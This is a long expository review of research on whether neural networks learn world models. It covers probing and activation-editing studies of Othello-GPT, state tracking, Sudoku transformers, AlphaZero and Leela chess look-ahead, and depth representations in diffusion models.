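Andreas avoids choosing between these definitions by treating "being a model" as a matter of degree, which depends on what questions a user can answer with the model and how much work that takes. You can use a map of the solar system to find how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. You could find that with an orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits. But an orrery has the orbits built in, so you can't use it to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. You can do that with a full gravitational simulation, but it requires much more computation and a more careful description of the starting conditions.

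Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe their definition as a way to test for a map. Richens and colleagues require a model at least as capable as an orrery, since transition probabilities let you simulate how the world changes over time. In 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between the two, and thought they could move towards answering harder questions when given tools or room to write out intermediate steps.

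The comparison also helps explain why edits have limited effects. Researchers can edit a language model so that it names Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google doesn't change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else, which doesn't make the rest of the map adjust.

A paper map also needs somebody to read it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell asks what uses the model when it is inside a brain or a machine. In the formal definition, the obvious candidate is f₂, the rest of the network, and the causal condition checks that f₂ uses the model. Mitchell also wants the model to be abstract and easy to use, which the formal definition does not require. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell compares Othello-GPT's many local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions fairly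 well by combining many circles, and doubts that the rules could adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Philosophers have a similar problem with the idea that a mental representation works by sharing a structure with what it represents. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Nicholas Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, objects that such correspondences are too easy to find. A correspondence helps explain what something represents only if the system uses it.

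Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to networks trained only on text and divides "use" into two requirements. Processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and the system must succeed because that structure matches what it is supposed to represent. An example from Shea fails the first requirement. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Williams gives an example that fails the second, in which distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with why the frog catches flies.

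The first requirement is close to the causal condition in the formal definition. The second has no equivalent there, because researchers choose W and φ. For example, a map of cities in a language model's activations might correspond to the cities' real positions or to the way people mention cities in text, which partly reflects those positions, and the diagram could commute for either.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a network's activations represent the facts or the statistics of its text. In English text, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit the true capitals more closely, then to fit the statistics of the text instead, and see which change improves the network's performance more. What counts as improvement depends on the training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly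 anybody noticed, "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for a network trained only to predict text, but the wrong one for a network that people had then trained to be truthful.

Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023. They pushed two language models' activations away from the correct coordinates of a city, and the models got worse at naming the country it is in. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had only learned to predict text. Williams adds that they didn't change how well the activations matched the text, which would have tested the rival explanation. The Othello case has a similar rival explanation, since a structure in the activations could correspond to the board or to regularities in the lists of moves.

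## Whether a board can be probed apart from the moves that produced it

In Othello, black can open with E3, white can reply F3, and black can continue with F4. Black can also play F4 first and E3 last. Both games reach the same board with white to move, and in both the disc on E4 turns black, then white, then black again. Othello-GPT receives a different move list in each case, so we can ask whether a probe of the model reads the board or some feature of the list.

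Reading the board "independently of the sequence" could mean that the probe's labels come from outside the network, for example from a program that plays through the moves. It could mean that the network's activations are the same after two different move orders that lead to the same board. Or it could mean that a probe fitted on lists of moves would still work if the network were given the same board in another format, such as a different notation.

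Almost every probing experiment has labels that come from outside the network. Researchers can use them to tell when a probe is wrong about the board, as the linear black-and-white probes often were. But the program that produces the labels works out the board from the same moves that the network receives, so a probe can match many of the labels by picking up something simpler than the board in the list of moves.

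### What the list of moves gives away

Discs never leave an Othello board. Let x(t, s) be 1 if move t was on square s, and 0 otherwise. After T moves, for any square outside the central four,

occupied(s) = x(1, s) + x(2, s) + … + x(T, s)

The central squares are always occupied, and any other square is occupied if the list includes a move there. A linear probe could therefore compute which squares are occupied from the raw list of moves as a plain sum, regardless of their order. No such sum gives the colours of the pieces.

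Li and colleagues knew this, so they never probed for occupancy alone. But "empty" is still one of the three classes their probes predict, so occupancy contributes to every score. Always predicting "empty" is right for about 53% of squares. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would score 53% plus half of the other 47%, or 76.5%.

The linear probes for black, white and empty were no more accurate than the 81% Garg got by recording who placed each disc and ignoring flips. They therefore give no evidence that the network works out any flips, but the nearly perfect "mine" and "yours" probes do.

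The network identifies the occupied squares almost immediately. Nanda and colleagues compared the vector that the first attention layer adds for a move with the probe's "empty" direction for the square played. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A probe that classified squares as empty or occupied was right 76.8% of the time just before this layer and 98.9% just after it.

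*MetaOthello* includes a variant in which a move deletes the discs it traps instead of flipping them. A square can then become empty again, so summing the moves played no longer shows which squares are occupied. Linear probes could still read the board accurately.

### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline, which doesn't use the network, is to guess the most common state of each square at each point in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that this was right 61.8% of the time. That figure is an average, and accuracy varies a lot over the game. Answering "empty" for every square scores 87.5% after four moves, when 56 of the 64 squares are empty, but about 6% after 56 moves.

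A network with random weights is a stronger baseline, because some information about the moves survives even random mixing. In the 2022 study, linear probes on a random network got about 73% of squares right, but Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. That is worse than always answering "empty", so the two studies must have fitted or scored the probes differently.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test the probe instead of the network. In their version, the experimenter gives every word an arbitrary label and checks how well the probe can learn the labels. If it learns them as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones means little. Shuffling the correct beliefs among inputs, as Shai and colleagues did for Mess3, has a similar purpose. But a control task can't rule out that a nonlinear probe has itself learned to flip discs, because the probe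 might learn the regular rules of Othello even if it fails to memorise arbitrary labels.

Comparing probes on a network's layers with a probe on its raw input shows most directly what the network has added. *MetaOthello* trained a network on a mixture of standard Othello and a game with a different flipping rule, then probed for the probability that the current game was standard. Probes on the first four layers did no better than a probe on the list of moves and their positions. From the fifth layer on, the probes were reliably about 90% accurate. The network had therefore computed something about which game was being played that a linear probe couldn't get from the list.

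Sometimes the best baseline is a network trained on slightly different data. Baldwin generated games in which each player favoured one of the four corners, and trained a network on them. A probe could tell which corner a player favoured 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on unbiased games. A player who favours a corner leaves more discs near it, so the board is usually enough to identify the corner.

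Garg combines such comparisons into one score. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The score is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the full list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is 100%. The record of who placed each disc gives a floor of 81%. The "mine" and "yours" probe reaches 99%, so it scores (99 − 81) / (100 − 81), or about 0.95. The linear black-and-white probes score roughly zero.

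The floor and ceiling also depend on the data. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several scientific studies, and probed for the total weight the studies should receive. On a new kind of data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe's share of the available range hardly changed (0.78 before and 0.82 after), so the lower R² doesn't by itself show that the representation got worse.

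### Two orders, one board

No published study appears to have directly compared Othello-GPT's activations after two different move orders that reach the same board, so the evidence on such transpositions is indirect.

We shouldn't expect two move orders that reach the same board to produce identical activations. The residual stream at the latest position starts as the code for the latest move, which is F4 after one order and E3 after the other. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and these can differ between the two orders. A sensible test would therefore compare only the part of the activations that represents the board, and measure whether changing the order alters it less than changing a single disc does.

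Accurate probes suggest that a board can be read the same way whichever order of moves produced it, since a probe that reads nearly every board correctly must nearly always give the same reading after two orders that reach the same board. The synthetic network also allows nearly the same continuations after both orders, as its compression score of 0.98 shows.

There is some evidence, however, that the board representation depends on the history of moves. Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had been in their current state. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate for squares that had been in that state for a while, but not too long. Two move orders can leave a disc the same colour but flip it at different times, so its colour might be easier to read after one order than after the other. These probes used the labels "black" and "white", which don't match how the network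 stores colour, so the effect might be weaker with "mine" and "yours".

The championship network failed on transpositions. Cao and colleagues conclude from this that a network can make legal moves almost every time, and a probe can decode the board from it almost perfectly, while the network is probably memorising statistics of its training sequences. This is possible in principle, but the championship network is a poor example because it was well short of perfect on both measures.

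Baldwin's most ambitious edit comes closest to separating the board from its moves. Baldwin ran the linear probe backwards to set the whole board at once, rather than changing one disc. Baldwin multiplied the desired reading for all 64 squares by the (pseudo-)inverse of the probe's matrix to get 512 activations that depended only on the board, not on the moves that led to it. Baldwin overwrote the residual stream with these activations after one layer and let the rest of the network run.

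The network's predictions mostly fitted the new board. In about 28,000 such tests, the edit worked best after the fourth or fifth layer. After an edit at an earlier layer, the board tended to revert to the real one, because later attention layers could still read the real moves. An edit at a later layer seemed to remove other information the network needed to find legal moves. So in a few middle layers, a board alone can replace most of what the network has computed from the moves.

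Transpositions are a fair test in Othello with random moves, where the board and the player to move are a sufficient statistic. In chess, the same arrangement of pieces can allow different moves, depending on castling rights and en passant captures. The result can also depend on the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and on which positions have already occurred. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that reused its evaluation of a position whenever another move order led to exactly the same state. When the state included all these details, most apparent transpositions disappeared, and reuse saved fewer than 0.2% of evaluations. A chess network may therefore be right to distinguish two histories that lead to the same arrangement of pieces.

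### How networks combine moves into a state

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board one move at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers work within this limit on a simpler task. They gave language models a sequence of shuffles of three or five objects and trained them to output the arrangement after each shuffle. One can translate many other problems, including the simulation of any finite automaton, into the five-object version of this task.

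A network can group consecutive shuffles in any way as long as it keeps their order. To combine four shuffles a, b, c and d, it can combine a with b and c with d at the same time, then combine the two results. After one layer, each position can hold the combined effect of the last two shuffles. This number doubles with each further layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. In the intermediate layers, most positions hold the effect of a block of shuffles, such as "the first object moves to third place", rather than the arrangement at any particular time.

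Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence of this method in some models. Other models started with a shortcut. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and knowing whether the total number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the possible arrangements. That total is a sum over the list of shuffles, so their order doesn't matter, just as the order of moves doesn't affect which squares are occupied in Othello. These models then computed the rest by combining blocks.

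The evidence came partly from a probe for the final arrangement, which succeeded on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers, as grouping predicts. The researchers also changed the first shuffle and then restored the original activations over different stretches of the sequence, to see which stretches still affected the answer at each layer. They found no evidence that the models simulated the shuffles one at a time. They caution that these patterns are necessary for each method but don't prove that a model uses it. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that grouped shuffles without the shortcut generally did better on longer sequences.

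This experiment also shows many histories ending in the same representation. Three objects have six arrangements. Near the last layers of a model that used the shortcut, the activations for these arrangements formed the corners of a triangular prism, with the odd arrangements on one triangular face and the even ones on the other. But unlike Othello-GPT, which never has to output a board, these models were trained to output the arrangement itself, so their last layers had to sort histories by arrangement.

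Othello moves may also be harder to combine in groups. Any two shuffles of five objects combine into one of the same 120 shuffles, but two Othello moves combine into a rule for what happens to every possible board, and that rule has no equally short description. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods for other tasks.

Othello-GPT seems to compute the board partly by copying and correcting information from earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces one example at the eighth move of a game. One head copied the fact that the disc on D2 was "mine" from move 6, when the same player was moving. Another took three discs that were "mine"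 at move 7 and marked them as the opponent's, because the turn had passed. The network also represented the fact that the latest move had flipped C3. This is one feature in one randomly chosen game, but it shows how partial boards from earlier positions can contribute to the current one.

### The same board in another notation

Othello-GPT can't receive a board as a picture or a list of discs because its only tokens are moves, but researchers can change the notation for those moves. *MetaOthello* trained one network on both standard Othello and a copy with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square in the standard game stood for a different square in the copy.

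A probe fitted on one notation doesn't work directly on the other. The average cosine similarity between matching probe directions, such as "C3 is mine" in each notation, was about 0.03, the same as for random directions. It rose to 0.98 after one set was rotated to match the other as closely as possible. The same step gave 0.68 for random directions, so even unrelated sets can look fairly similar after rotation.

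In a second test, the researchers fitted one rotation to the network's activations on pairs of matching games. They then gave the network new games in the standard notation and rotated the activations at a chosen layer. At any layer except the last, this made the network predict the matching moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did far worse than uniform guessing. The network therefore arranges the board in the same way for both notations but stores it in different directions. Finding the rotation still requires matching games, and both notations are still lists of moves.

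In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard compared different networks in a similar way. They trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They then looked for a linear map that would align one model's last-layer activations with another's. One version matched the two models' activations at the same point in the same game. The other used no matched pairs, relying instead on a method for translating between languages without a dictionary. Neither version needs labels for the squares.

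The abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy" in matching without pairs, which the paper describes as a model identifying the right positions on a board. But the main results are cosine similarities between two models' activations after alignment, and these range from 72.6% to 97.2% without matched pairs. A similarity of 97% doesn't mean that a model got the contents of 97% of the squares right.

Two models' representations could also align because both encode the list of moves or how far the game has gone. The random baseline of 0.68 in *MetaOthello* came from a different comparison, but it shows why alignment scores need a baseline, and the results table has none for untrained models. The models in the table were trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions in synthetic games were illegal 24% to 38% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for models trained on the full set. High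 similarity between models that hadn't learned the rules well is weak evidence of a shared board.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which squares a model encoded most similarly. In their examples, the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board. This is evidence about the board's layout, which is the same in every game, not about which discs are where.

### Sudoku, where the rules have no order

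Sudoku separates the order of the data from the structure of the world more cleanly than Othello does. Its rules restrict only how often a digit appears in each row, column and 3 × 3 box of the 9 × 9 grid, not the order in which digits are placed. If five cells each have only one possible digit, a solver can fill them in 120 orders and reach the same grid, though a language model still has to receive the placements one after another.

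In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of a program solving 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each record lists the clues, then the program's placements, with each pair of cell and digit written as one token. The program first filled cells that had only one possible digit, then placed digits that had only one possible cell in some row, column or box. If neither rule applied, it guessed, and backtracked if the guess failed. It made its choices in random order, so the network couldn't rely on a fixed sequence of cells. On 150,000 new puzzles, the network got 98.4% of cells right and completed 97.5% of grids correctly.

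Kniazev and Fijalkow applied three kinds of linear probe after the last clue. Probes for which digit was in a particular cell peaked at about 80%. Probes for whether a digit was still possible in a cell and probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a digit were both essentially perfect in the middle layers. The row, column and box probes also stayed accurate in the last layer.

They conclude that the network organises the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes, not by cells. The probe directions support this. If the direction for "5 is possible here" is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box, then the directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one of the three, 2/3 when they share two, and 0 when they share none. The measured averages in the sixth layer were about 0.33, 0.65 and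 0.

The raw-input baseline changes what the probe scores mean, however. Let x(r, c, d) be 1 if the clues place digit d in row r and column c. A digit appears at most once in a row, so

"d is in row r" = x(r, 1, d) + x(r, 2, d) + … + x(r, 9, d)

Columns and boxes work the same way, and a digit is possible in an empty cell when all three sums are zero. A linear probe on the list of clues could therefore answer all of these questions perfectly, including which digit is in which cell. None of this information is "learned" in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose. More interestingly, the network made the contents of each cell, which the list gives directly, harder to read, and made the facts that determine which digits are allowed easy to read.

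Edits show that the network uses these facts. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions and edited the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in that cell's row, column and box. At the most effective layer, this changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases. The edit also had unintended effects. Marking a digit as already present can only remove options, so the new prediction should still have been allowed on the original grid, but it was allowed only about three quarters of the time.

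Several attention heads also specialised in particular parts of the grid, such as one box or three neighbouring rows. They lowered the scores of digits already there and raised the scores of missing ones. When the researchers replaced the output of one of three such heads with its average, illegal placements became more likely in that head's part of the grid but not in a comparable part.

The last layer deals with cells that have only one possible digit left. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons there that each respond when one particular cell is down to a single digit. All 81 cells have at least one such neuron, and ten have two. The earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first for that cell in 98.8% of cases. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, so it picks the cell to fill while the earlier layers pick the digit.

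To test this, the researchers took 1,000 positions with two such cells and replaced the activity of the neurons for one cell with their average activity. The probability of the correct placement in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly.

The probes fitted after the last clue were also applied, unchanged, to later points in the solution, when the network itself had filled in much of the grid. Fully correct readings fell towards zero as the grid filled up, mostly because the probes' cut-offs no longer suited a nearly full grid. In the middle layers, the probes still almost always gave a higher score to a row, column or box that contained a given digit than to one that didn't. The same directions therefore kept their meaning throughout the solution.

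Kniazev and Fijalkow didn't compare the network's activations when the same placements were made in different orders, although Sudoku makes this easy. They also studied only one size of network, trained on one kind of puzzle. Their results show that a network can receive a sequence and organise it by rules that don't depend on order, but the code they found still came from training on sequences.

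## Networks that receive the whole board or picture at once

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from a list of moves. Chess networks usually receive the board directly, as a grid marking which piece is on each square. A probe that found the pieces in such a network would only be reading the input back, so it wouldn't show that the network had learned the board. More interesting targets are facts the network has to compute from the position, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. Similarly, an image network receives the colour of every pixel but would have to compute how far away anything is.

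### Why the pieces are not the whole position

The full state of a chess game includes some of its history as well as the arrangement of the pieces, which is why many apparent transpositions aren't real ones. A player may castle only if the king and rook have never moved, may capture a pawn en passant only immediately after it has advanced two squares, and can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time.

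AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives some of the missing facts as extra inputs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that receives the current position, the seven before it, and extra inputs for the side to move, the castling rights, how often the position has occurred, and two move counters. The listed inputs don't include en passant rights, which the previous position would reveal, so the current position and its extra inputs don't quite capture the full state, although McGrath and colleagues write that they do. The paper also describes the earlier positions as improving play only marginally. Even eight positions can't show whether the next move would repeat a position from much earlier in the game.

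Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the same tradition, also originally received past positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found these inconvenient, so for *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* they fine-tuned the network to work without them. Their version receives only the current positions of the pieces, castling rights and a few similar facts.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a transformer that receives a single chess position as a line of text 79 tokens long. This input is a sequence, but its order follows the layout of the board rather than the order of moves in the game.

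### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a good place to look for human chess concepts because it had never trained on human games. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to the network's input. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one is the evaluation from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written rules for judging positions.

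They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and fitted linear probes after each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during training. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the probes for using many of them. They also fitted probes to the raw input and to random numbers assigned to the positions.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input. The activations had an advantage because they outnumber the input numbers by more than two to one. But an untrained network has just as many activations, and the probe for Stockfish's evaluation did very badly early in training. After 64,000 of the million training steps, it explained more than 75% of the variation in the evaluation by the tenth block.

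Another probe tested whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. It was more accurate deeper in the network, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's possible moves. The Stockfish probe's errors also suggest this. Its largest errors included 12 positions where its score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such captures because its search handles them, whereas the AlphaZero network's evaluation seems to account for them.

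Whether the network "learned" the difference between the two players' piece counts depends heavily on the penalty applied to the probes. Probes could easily predict each count from the raw input, but they could predict the difference only after the network was trained. The difference is a simple subtraction, so a linear probe without the penalty could have found it in the input.

These probes show only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searched the network for concepts that human players don't already have. The researchers checked that they could teach each concept to another AI system, then had four leading grandmasters study puzzles based on the concepts to see whether people could understand and apply them. If a world model has to be understandable to people, it may therefore meet that requirement only after somebody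 has studied it.

### Future moves in Leela

Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible lines of play. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer with a separate residual stream for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

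To test this, they made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square from the changed board's run into the original board's run. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, averaged 0.55.

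One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, though the network has about 1.5 million such connections. A probe that compared activations on pairs of squares also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

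The results don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the puzzles were unusually hard and Leela solved all of them. But when it does look ahead, it represents more than the current state, since the third move depends on how the game would continue if both sides played well. Representing that move is closer to simulating the effects of actions than anything found in the Othello experiments.

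*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. Probes could find the fifth move and, much less reliably, the seventh. Cruz also used 609 puzzles in which Leela was roughly undecided between two lines of play. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs both lines. Cruz cautions that this could still be sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning.

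### Right answers that don't reach the output

Leela can also rank the right move highest in an earlier layer and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move ranked highest at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked highest at an earlier layer but not in the final output. These puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead, as probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

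In these puzzles the network usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. But in a separate set of ordinary puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved without it, so the edit must do more than restore solutions the network had already found.

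In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) edited something closer to a fact about the current board. They broke a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of features, including one for squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. In the position they studied most closely, White can give checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend that pawn because a knight on g7 blocks it.

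Lin and colleagues copied the rook feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the checkmating move fell from 29% to 9%. The edit resembles flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, except that it changed a fact the network has to compute from the board. This test used only one position, but in a larger sample, 99.3% of the squares the feature marked fitted its description.

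### Would a network trained to win keep the whole board?

In the comments under Nanda's post on Othello-GPT, one reader suggested training a network to play legal moves first and then adding layers that learn to win. Gwern doubted that the finished network would keep a full model of the board, because a network trained just to win needs to distinguish two positions only if the difference affects how to win. Gwern imagined a version of Othello in which a player can win on the first turn by pressing a button. A perfect player would press it and never learn anything else about the game.

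The championship Othello network, whose poor representation of the board Gwern cited as evidence, was trained to predict human moves, not to win. It also learned from far fewer games than the synthetic network. Its poor representation therefore isn't evidence about training to win.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, replied that real training stops well before perfect play. Turner added that many different networks can play the same perfect moves, and that some might use a world model to do so. Gwern agreed that, outside simple problems like Othello, most networks would probably keep traces of what they had learned about the world.

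Some of the chess evidence fits Gwern's argument. In AlphaZero, information about threats is easiest to read in the early blocks and much harder later on. Cruz's probes for future moves become much less accurate in Leela's last layer. Lin and colleagues found that, by the last layer, nearly all the influence on the network's preferred move came from the squares where that move starts and ends. However, Leela's output stage computes each move's score from just those two squares, so they would find this even if the network kept information about the rest of the board.

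Piece counts, however, remain readable throughout AlphaZero. As in a transformer, each block adds to the previous block's activations, so information tends to survive unless something removes it. Piece counts also matter for winning, so keeping them doesn't contradict Gwern.

A better test is a part of the board that makes no difference to the best move, and Lin and colleagues happened to find one. In the position with the checkmate on h7, White also has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate. When they removed the pawn, the probability of the checkmating move rose from 29% to 92%. The network was keeping an irrelevant part of the board and using it, which made its play worse.

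Gwern's argument is about perfect players, and Leela's network is not perfect. It is also trained to make predictions rather than simply to win. One output learns to predict how often a tree search would explore each move, and another predicts the result of the game. To do this well, the network has to distinguish many positions that have the same best move. Gwern may be right about what a perfect player needs, but these networks are too imperfect, and too much like predictors, to confirm it.

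### Depth in generated pictures

In training, a latent diffusion model receives a compressed image with random noise added, usually along with a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examines whether such a network represents the scene in the picture. Linear probes recovered how far away each part of the scene was and which parts belonged to the main object, although the network had never received depth measurements. The probes worked early in image generation, while the picture still looked like noise to a person. Editing the representations they found changed the layout of the finished picture.

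Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the world during training is the scene in front of the camera. The observation function takes the photograph, compresses it and adds noise. The model space is the set of possible depth maps, or of possible outlines of the main object. Depth can't be read directly from the network's input, since a dark patch can be near or far. A photograph also can't fully determine depth, because a doll's house photographed from close up can look like a full-sized room. The model space should therefore contain relative depths rather than distances in metres.

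When the network generates a new picture, there is no real scene to measure, so the labels have to come from the finished picture, for example from another program that estimates depth. The probe then predicts that program's estimates, including its mistakes, and "the world" is the scene the picture appears to show.

The noise also means that the network should represent something like a belief. Write the noisy picture as

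y = ax + bε

where x is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and a and b are known numbers that set how much of each there is. If the training error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, the best possible prediction is

(y − a × average of x given y) / b

To compute it, the network has to average over all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probabilities. When the noise is heavy, these pictures can show very different scenes. An ideal observer would therefore have a belief about the scene, as a poker player has about hidden cards. But this belief comes from a single noisy picture, and the definition includes no rule for how one scene turns into another.

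### Whether the steps and the games bring the sequence back

A diffusion model removes noise in a sequence of steps, but these are steps in producing one picture, and the scene doesn't change from one moment to the next. In the simplest version of the method, the steps have the Markov property, since each new picture depends only on the previous one and the prompt. At each step the network receives only the current noisy picture, the prompt and the noise level. A researcher can fit a probe at one step without using the activations from any other.

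The labels can still depend on later steps. If those steps add no randomness, the current picture and the prompt determine the finished picture, so the correct depth map is a function of a single input. If they do add randomness, the same noisy picture can lead to different scenes, and a probe can at best recover the probabilities of different depths. The order of the steps is needed to show that depth appears early, but not to show that the network represents depth at a given step.

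The same objection applies to chess, because the training positions come from games. AlphaZero isn't a clean example of a network without sequences, since its input includes seven earlier positions. Jenner and colleagues' version of Leela is a better example, because one could give it the puzzles in any order without changing its activations or the correct answers. If every position were a single token drawn at random, the causal states would contain no information about checkmates or future moves.

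The third move of a chess puzzle depends on how the rules let one position lead to another. To say that Leela represents that move, we have to assume a world with states and transitions, even though the network receives only one position. We don't have to assume that any state is hidden, or that the network infers it from a series of observations. To say that a network represents a depth map, we don't even have to assume transitions, because nothing in the scene has to move.
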